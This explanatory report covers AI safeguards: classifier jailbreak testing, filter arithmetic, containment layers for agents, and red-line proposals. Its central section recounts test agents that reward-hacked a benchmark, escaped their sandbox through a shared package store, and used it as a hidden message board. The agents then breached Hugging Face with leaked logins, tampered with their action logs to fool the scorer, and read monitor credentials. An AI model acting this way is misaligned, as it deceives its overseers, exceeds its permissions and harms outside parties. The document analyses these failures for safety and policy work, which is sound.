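The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. In an example about chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry but not how to obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers about both kinds of subject. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and disguised versions, then train the classifiers on the full set. When a new danger emerges, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

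Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for success. It estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most requests in a field. Nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, although some participants extracted harmful information. The prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

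The researchers then built a system that needed less computing and tested it with automated attacks that they had kept out of its training. The guarded model refused more than 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These modest increases apply to the second system, not the one that people attacked for 3,000 hours, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

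*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system. It replaces the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request, because an answer that looks harmless by itself can be dangerous in light of the question. This change alone would have required more computing, so the developers added a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activity as it writes and needs almost no extra computing. In the final version, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

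The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks (earlier design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
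| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier (final design) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The final design uses about 29 times less computing than the earlier design. The paper's headline figure of fortyfold compares it instead with the paper's own exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any design in the table. The final design refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Most of that improvement did not come from the new design, since the researchers' own version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073%.

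The evidence that the final design resists attack better is encouraging but thin. Testers worked on it for about 1,736 hours, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such finds on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different models, and the questions were not always the same. A bounty programme can also miss weaknesses. Participants found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the third design, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

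### The arithmetic of a rare danger

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose that a system receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Then

harmful requests that pass = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

harmless requests blocked = 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The filter also blocks 950 harmful requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless. A company that treated every blocked request as proof of bad intent would mostly punish innocent people.

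The developer can lower the threshold to catch some of the remaining 50, but the filter will then block more harmless requests. A better classifier that caught just as many harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would block about 5,000 harmless requests instead of 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, so biologists and chemists may have harmless requests refused more often than the overall rate suggests.

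The 50 requests that pass are not equally dangerous either. Sharma and colleagues argue that an untrained person would need detailed, correct answers to many questions to carry out a complex scientific process. If a project needed ten answers, and each request independently had a 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that all ten passed at the first attempt would be 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But a universal jailbreak that works on one question usually works on the others, so the attacker's chances of success on each question are not independent. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks, and why an average catch rate can make a filter look safer than it is.

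### When a second filter helps

Developers often add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose that filters A and B each miss 5% of harmful requests and that either can block a request. If their errors are independent, B misses 5% of the requests that A misses, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or two or three of the 1,000 harmful requests in the example. If B misses half of the requests that A misses, 25 get through. If both filters always miss the same requests, 50 get through, as many as with one filter. When the errors are independent, adding the second filter also nearly doubles the number of harmless requests blocked, to about 20,000.

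Classifiers are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers often train them on similar examples. They therefore tend to share blind spots, and an attacker will search for requests that all of them miss. In the *Second Key Update*, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers of safeguards.

Developers can, however, choose filters whose errors overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores matched an ordinary classifier's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' scores matched each other, even though the researchers had trained all three on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two ordinary classifiers brought only modest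 gains. The errors of the probe and the classifier are still not independent, so multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection they provide together.

The arrangement of the filters matters too. In Anthropic's final design, the full classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe passes on, so anything the probe misses gets through. If a first stage misses 1% of harmful requests, and a second stage misses 5% of those that reach it, together they miss

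1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%

which is worse than the second stage would do alone. The advantage of this arrangement is that the first stage can flag suspicious exchanges freely, because a flag there leads to another check and not to a refusal. Developers can therefore set its threshold low enough to miss very little, and still save computing and spare most users a wrongful refusal.

Safeguards of different kinds may fail together less often than two classifiers do. Developers combine data filtering, refusal training, classifiers and monitoring after release, including of agents' actions. Engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in several slices seldom line up. But layers can also fail together for ordinary reasons. During Anthropic's first test, the output classifier worked, but a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after it had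 flagged an answer.

### How much harder attacks have become

The best defences have improved, but attackers still get past them. The *Second Key Update*, published in November 2025, reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. This figure comes from the developers' own tests of planted instructions, so it is weak evidence of how often requests for help with weapons succeed, which many developers guard against more heavily.

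For those requests, a more useful measure is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse, which is among the kinds of misuse that developers defend against most heavily. When the report was published, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

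Progress has been much slower elsewhere. AISI found that some recent systems failed against basic, widely available attacks, while others resisted specialists for many hours. The same system could be much easier to attack on subjects other than biology, and some forbidden requests needed no jailbreak. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and attributes the differences mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

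A more recent comparison found similar unevenness between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks built from publicly known techniques against each of four leading models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that the attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The attacks produced none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even after FAR.AI had spent more than $14,200.

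These results show that companies can defend a model against well-known attacks, and that in mid-2026 some leading companies had not done so. Even the two strongest models may still be vulnerable, and FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". A determined attacker would try new methods, or take the request to a weaker model. FAR.AI is also not fully independent, because it has helped Anthropic test versions of its classifiers.

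Automation may make the hours an expert needs to break a system a less reliable measure of its security. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the searching, an attack that once took seven hours of specialist work may take later attackers much less time. Companies that host their models can at least repair weaknesses as testers report them.

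According to AISI, the main value of strong safeguards is that they give governments and companies time to prepare before the abilities of the most capable systems become cheap and widely available. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Unless defences for open-weight models improve, that leaves little time to prepare.

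## Limiting and watching agents that act

A chatbot filter checks one exchange at a time. An agent may take thousands of actions to complete a task, and each can look permissible even when the whole sequence does harm. Installing a software package, reading a shared folder and leaving a note in it are all routine. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used steps like these on the way to breaking into another company's servers.

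The number of steps also raises the risk. Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a limit at each step. Over 2,000 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18%

This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they seldom are. A stuck agent becomes more likely to try something unusual, and one forbidden step, such as obtaining a password, makes others possible.

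Running many agents at once adds to the risk. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the agents can exchange messages, the others can then use the same way out.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because this freedom could let them override human control. It argues instead for systems that leave people some control. AI companies do build agents that write and run code, and rely on several layers of safeguards to contain them.

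### The layers around an agent

Developers first restrict an agent's permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that sorts invoices should not have the payroll system's password. This protects the payroll system whatever the agent tries to do, but the agent can still misuse the access it needs.

Developers test agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. Most tasks need something from outside, such as software packages, so developers usually leave a few controlled openings. The sandbox is then only as secure as the services behind those openings.

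A developer can make the agent wait for approval before it takes risky actions. People cannot check thousands of actions carefully, so OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. The reviewer can block the action or refer it to the user. This safeguard works only if the agent waits for a real answer, which GPT-6 Astra did not always do in AISI's tests.

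Monitoring covers what an agent does, including its commands, logins and network connections. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can search this text for signs of deception or of attempts to get around a safeguard. This may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the reasoning is readable and matches what the agent then does.

The last layer is shutdown. Staff need to know which runs to stop and have the means and authority to stop them quickly, because monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on the alerts.

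### Impossible tasks and early warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and wrote.

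The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures skill at attacking software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw.

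Many of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the program through that flaw. ExploitGym's creators put the share at roughly 30–40%. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Compared with any of the other 700 tasks, an unsolved one was

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up in these discussions.

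About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though with more safeguards. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it.

The first signs of trouble came during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through an internal store that supplied software packages. Four days later, an agent in another training run left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board.

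By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access around that time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and its message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents stayed so active that the store broke down on 4 July, and responders discovered the administrator access only after that.

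They took the store offline, rebuilt it, withdrew a login that many of the agents had shared and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents used it to reach the internet again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

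OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up what became the main message board for the attack, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, the board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them for other agents. The next day, agents used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extract confidential data from its servers and then run commands on them. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

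The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also used an outside user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application that another company's customer was running. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

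OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept a false solution. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get past that check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not set it up, and the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

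The agents organised much of the work themselves. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would give the group information but probably make them fail their own tasks.

According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the attack to help the wider effort to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. These agents had found a forbidden channel and were mostly stuck on impossible tasks, so the figure does not apply to agents in general.

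At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), some entries show a different action from the one the agent took. All the alterations METR found were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. More extensive tampering might have been hard to detect.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. However, METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two statements may refer to different logs or periods, but neither report explains the difference.

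METR's investigation also had limits. Its researchers could not read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had sometimes misled it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of both.

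### How OpenAI found out

The attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

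Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. This model was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved. They contacted the company and realised that both were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

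Every layer either failed or was missing:

| Layer | What OpenAI had in place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | One login to the package store for many agents, until 5 July | Agents gained administrator access, and regained it after the rebuild |
| Isolation | Sandboxes with no direct internet access | Agents reached the internet through the store |
| Approval | No automatic review of risky actions, unlike in OpenAI's products | Agents acted without a check |
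| Monitoring | Alerts for unusual activity; monitoring of reasoning mainly for internal coding work | Alerts in June and early July did not lead staff to the wider problem |
| Shutdown | Staff could stop runs | Staff let the June run continue and restarted testing on 7 July |

The agents helped one another, but the layers of isolation also depended on the same few services. The store supplied software, carried the messages and provided the route to the internet, so a single weak point undermined the agents' isolation both from one another and from the outside world.

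Companies other than OpenAI have had similar incidents. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents have also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the number of runs in which such an incident could have occurred has not been published. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including how the behaviour arose in training.

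### The UN panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the incident. The panel's announcement of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were now present together in a real system.

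The panel's main argument distinguishes errors from misalignment. In passages of the brief quoted by Common Dreams, a news site, the panel explains that a system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and that a more capable system will make fewer such errors. But if a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's, greater ability can make matters worse, because the system pursues that goal more effectively. The panel classes the Hugging Face incident as misalignment because the agents worked together to cheat on the test, a goal nobody had assigned them.

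Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that the panel also calls the agents' conduct malicious, because they identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, then carried them out and tried to hide them. The panel says the agents lack humanlike awareness, emotion and moral understanding, so it does not mean that they felt ill will.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. In its view, stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control agents today, and safeguards designed now may not work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. The panel reached a similar judgement in its first report, in July. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, quotes it as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI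 agents will not violate instructions".

On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### An ordinary security failure?

A less alarming interpretation of the incident is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests in a badly secured environment, which security engineers already know how to prevent. The UN panel itself calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* points out that people had deliberately removed the guardrails and were slow to step in.

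Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company had given many agents the same login, and the machines that agents took over on 19 July had a publicly known flaw. If staff had ended the ExploitGym run on 27 June and kept the tests closed until they understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened.

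An early account from Hugging Face seemed to support this. In Fortune (2026), an employee who had helped write the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but METR later read their reasoning, which shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, even if they were careful not to cause damage.

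The security explanation also does not easily account for the previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could not have patched these in advance, and when it blocked the first set, the agents found others within two days. Known remedies such as stronger isolation would still have helped, because they limit how far an intruder can get after defeating one control. But they would have had to withstand agents that kept searching for new weaknesses.

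In its own analysis, OpenAI partly blames training for the agents' attempts to get out, which poor defences do not explain. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, which the interface did not allow. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time anyway, and the scoring rewarded it. This was reward hacking by a system able to attack real computers. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the research model's training. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply.

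The evidence therefore supports both interpretations. Weak security explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, and training helps explain why they tried. Better sandboxes could have prevented the damage without changing the agents' tendency to break out. That tendency matters in commercial use, where agents often need the internet access and logins that a secure test environment can deny them.

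The panel's warning that current training can lead agents to adopt "goals of their own" goes further than the facts of this case. The agents did adopt aims that nobody had given them, such as gaining access to Hugging Face, but METR links these aims to getting a passing score on the test, which is close to what training rewards. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done greater harm for some other purpose.

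### Pauses and new safeguards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut off its research agents' access to outside networks. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights away. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use. OpenAI allows models to be used again for particular kinds of work, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on their environment and network access.

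These measures applied to particular models and tests. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development as a whole to slow down, warning that people could lose control of the systems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him within hours, while Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, was the most vocal critic. The newspaper notes that Nvidia may have the most to lose if companies spend less on hardware.

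OpenAI has also changed how it runs agents in research. It now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, so that getting past one set is not enough to escape. It is extending its monitoring of written reasoning and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Such a rule might have stopped the run on 27 June, when staff saw the problem and let the test continue.

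During training, OpenAI plans to penalise unsafe behaviour in more kinds of tasks and to set thresholds for stopping a run when misalignment appears. It will also test models that it does not intend to release, which closes an important gap because one such model was behind most of the attack.

OpenAI offers some evidence that the safeguards would work. It says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The instructions and software in OpenAI's products could also make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

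These are OpenAI's own results, on an incident it had already studied. A monitor that recognises this attack may miss one that looks different, and OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the monitor would raise. The hundredfold reduction is hard to interpret without the original rate. If 5% of runs had attacked outside systems before, the new rate would be 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Among 20,000 agents, that would still mean about ten attempts, and in July a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and shared them with the rest.

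AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a month after OpenAI set out its plan, suggests that the tendency to exceed limits remains. OpenAI may have done much of Astra's training before it could apply the lessons of July, so the result is not a fair test of the new training measures. But it does mean OpenAI still has to rely on the layers around its agents.

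## Stating which behaviours must never occur

Nobody can judge whether a system's safeguards are good enough until they have said what the safeguards must prevent. A requirement that the system be "safe" is too vague to test, because a tester could read every answer the model gave and still not be able to count the unsafe ones. Instructions for opening a lock are harmless when given to an apprentice locksmith but useful to a burglar, and people disagree about whether a crude joke does any harm.

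In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that "safe" is too general to define because it depends on context and culture. But he thinks some behaviours are so plainly unsafe that people can define them reasonably clearly, and that developers should have to prove their systems will not show them. A red line is a specific behaviour of this kind that an AI system must never show, whoever asks for it. Russell was already proposing in September 2023 that governments set red lines (Fortune, 2023). *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports three examples he gave to reporters in Hong Kong in January 2025. AI systems should not replicate themselves without permission, break into other computer systems, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons.

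### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

In March 2025, Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council on AI published a short paper, *AI red lines*. It separates unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, limits use when it restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance. A rule about behaviour would forbid an AI agent to spy on someone through a webcam, even if that would help with a user's legitimate request. Authorities usually enforce limits on use by punishing people who break them afterwards. For limits on behaviour, they can also set design requirements that a system must meet before release.

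Some proposals combine limits on how people use AI with limits on how the system behaves. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, lists impersonation under both: users may not direct a system to impersonate someone, and the system may never claim to be human.

Other proposals forbid an ability. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the web page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign, gives the example of a ban on systems "capable of" replicating themselves without human authorisation. A tester can check for the ability by telling a system to copy itself and seeing whether it can, but checking for the behaviour means seeing whether it does so without permission. An agent that can copy files and rent servers already has much of the ability, so a ban on the ability could outlaw products that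 never misuse it. A preprint from December 2024 is titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, but whether such systems have broken a rule depends on whether the rule forbids the ability or the behaviour.

### What makes a good red line

The council names three desirable properties of a red line. It should be clear, so that people can define and measure the behaviour it prohibits. That behaviour should be obviously unacceptable, meaning it does severe harm and plainly violates social norms. And the line should be universal, applying in the same way across contexts, countries and times.

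Few behaviours have all three. The council lists nine candidates without recommending that governments adopt any of them, and concedes that some fall short. Countries differ in their defamation laws and in which groups they protect from discrimination. Even the ban on physically attacking people might exempt military systems. Universality is also a political problem. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said in an interview with Goldberg for *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, particularly between richer and poorer countries.

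The council adds that compliance should be difficult, "well beyond simple output filters", even though a filter that reliably stopped the behaviour would protect the public. It wants red lines to push developers towards better safety engineering, including rigorous testing and monitoring of the whole system.

The article on the OECD's site suggests making a line precise by describing one case that is definitely acceptable and another that is definitely not, then working through examples to narrow the grey area between them. Russell's three examples leave very different grey areas.

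### Breaking into computers

Security testers use the same techniques as criminals, so banning the techniques would remove a useful defence. The council forbids only unauthorised access, so whether access is forbidden depends on permission.

An agent clearly has permission to exploit a flaw in a machine that its client owns and has listed for testing. OpenAI's agents clearly lacked permission when they used logins they had found on the internet to enter Hugging Face's servers. Other cases are harder to judge. A client may list an address that turns out to belong to its hosting provider. A user may claim to own a server, and the agent cannot check. An agent may find a password in a folder it is allowed to read and try it on a system nobody mentioned.

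A rule can settle most of these cases by ignoring what the agent believes. The agent may enter only the machines on a written list fixed before the run starts, and entering any other machine is a violation. A tester can then find violations in the access logs. A harmless login will sometimes count as a violation, and somebody still has to check that the client owns the machines on the list.

The line does well on clarity and unacceptability, but less well on universality, because intelligence agencies break into computers too. Experts who met in London in December 2025 expected governments and companies to cite national security to evade red lines on loss of control, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Governments and companies would probably do the same with a line against break-ins.

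### When an agent has copied itself

The article on the OECD's site treats a ban on self-replication as one of the easier prohibitions to define, because self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The ban is harder to define when agents start other agents.

A running agent consists of a model's weights, the software that runs them, and the instructions and notes for its task. When it hands part of a job to a second agent, it usually opens another session with a model on the developer's servers and passes on some instructions, without copying any weights. If every new session counts as a copy, a ban on self-copying also forbids ordinary delegation.

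A narrower definition would count only copying the weights to a computer outside the developer's control. This definition is clear, but a company could largely comply by securing the weights, without changing how the model behaves. The definition would also exclude an agent that used a stolen account to start hundreds of sessions nobody was watching. And it makes little sense for open-weight models, which anyone may download.

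The council objects to self-replication because copies can undermine human control, particularly if they evade shutdown. This reason for the ban suggests a better definition, in which a forbidden copy is any further agent that the people responsible for the first one cannot find and stop. That definition would allow ordinary delegation but forbid the hidden sessions on a stolen account. A tester could check for forbidden copies by shutting down the first agent and seeing what was still running.

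Even this definition would not cover everything that worries people about replication. OpenAI's agents regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind, so the access outlasted the agents that first gained it without any of them having to copy itself.

### Advice on weapons of mass destruction

The council admits that helping someone to build a biological weapon is difficult to define, even though it is as obviously unacceptable as any behaviour on the council's list. *AILuminate* (2025), a set of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, accepts answers that describe how people create or use such weapons and rejects answers that enable, encourage or endorse their creation. These categories can overlap, because whether an answer enables someone to create a weapon depends on who reads it.

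Let p₀ be a person's chance of succeeding without the answer, and p₁ the chance with it. The help that the answer gives is

p₁ − p₀

A novice with no laboratory skills may gain almost nothing from one correct detail, and a specialist who already knows it gains nothing. Someone who has the skills and lacks only that detail could gain a great deal. The text is the same in all three cases, so a tester cannot tell from it alone whether the system broke the rule.

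The user's purpose is just as hard to establish. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and the attacker can lie about the reason. Someone can also split a project into many questions that each look harmless, or spread them across several companies' systems.

A workable rule has to replace knowledge and purpose with things a tester can observe. The article on the OECD's site proposes that a system never give an unauthorised user detailed, actionable help associated with real bioweapons processes. Specialists would have to list the processes, and someone would have to vet the researchers who need access. The system would refuse legitimate scientists who lacked clearance, and it would miss any route to a weapon that the specialists had left out. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons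 started to list ways people might misuse AI in its field.

### A requirement that a tester could check

The line against breaking into computers is the easiest of the three to turn into a test. A regulator might write:

> When an agent carries out a security test with internet access, up to 2,000 steps and a written list of permitted machines, it must not gain access to a machine outside that list in more than 1 in 10,000 runs. The developer must show this with 95% confidence.

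This specifies a behaviour, a setting, a maximum rate and a confidence level, and each choice leaves something out.

"Gaining access" could mean logging in, running a command or reading private data. Failed attempts would not count, so an agent that constantly tried to break in but lacked the skill would pass, while a more capable successor with the same tendency would fail. A regulator could count attempts instead, but would then have to decide whether scanning a machine for weaknesses is an attempt. Neither version would cover an agent that writes an attack for the user to run, or one that wrecks a machine on the permitted list.

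The setting covers only security tests, so it leaves out work like the spreadsheet task that led to OpenAI's first warning. It also covers only one agent at a time and does not specify whether the developer's classifiers are on. They were off when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra.

The maximum rate replaces the word "never" because no finite number of runs can show that a rate is zero. At a million runs a day, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would still allow 100 break-ins a day. Such a limit also treats looking around an empty server the same as stealing medical records. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that the acceptable level should depend on what people need protection from, whether or not developers yet know how to achieve it.

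The same article considers statistical error bounds insufficient because an average rate is a poor guide to deliberate attacks. A regulator could also require that a skilled team with 500 hours fail to find any input that raises the rate above 1%. This test would still not cover attackers with more time or better methods.

A confidence level of 95% means that a system whose true rate exceeded the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose that a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of a system, all just over the limit, and that each independently has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

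1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

so the regulator would need to know about every attempt, including the failures. The maximum rate and the confidence level together determine how many runs the test needs.

### The Global Call and the official response

Before the Global Call, governments had promised to work on common limits. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to agreeing on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that their statement lacked specifics.

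The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories ask governments to agree internationally on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Their launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The number had passed 300 by July 2026.

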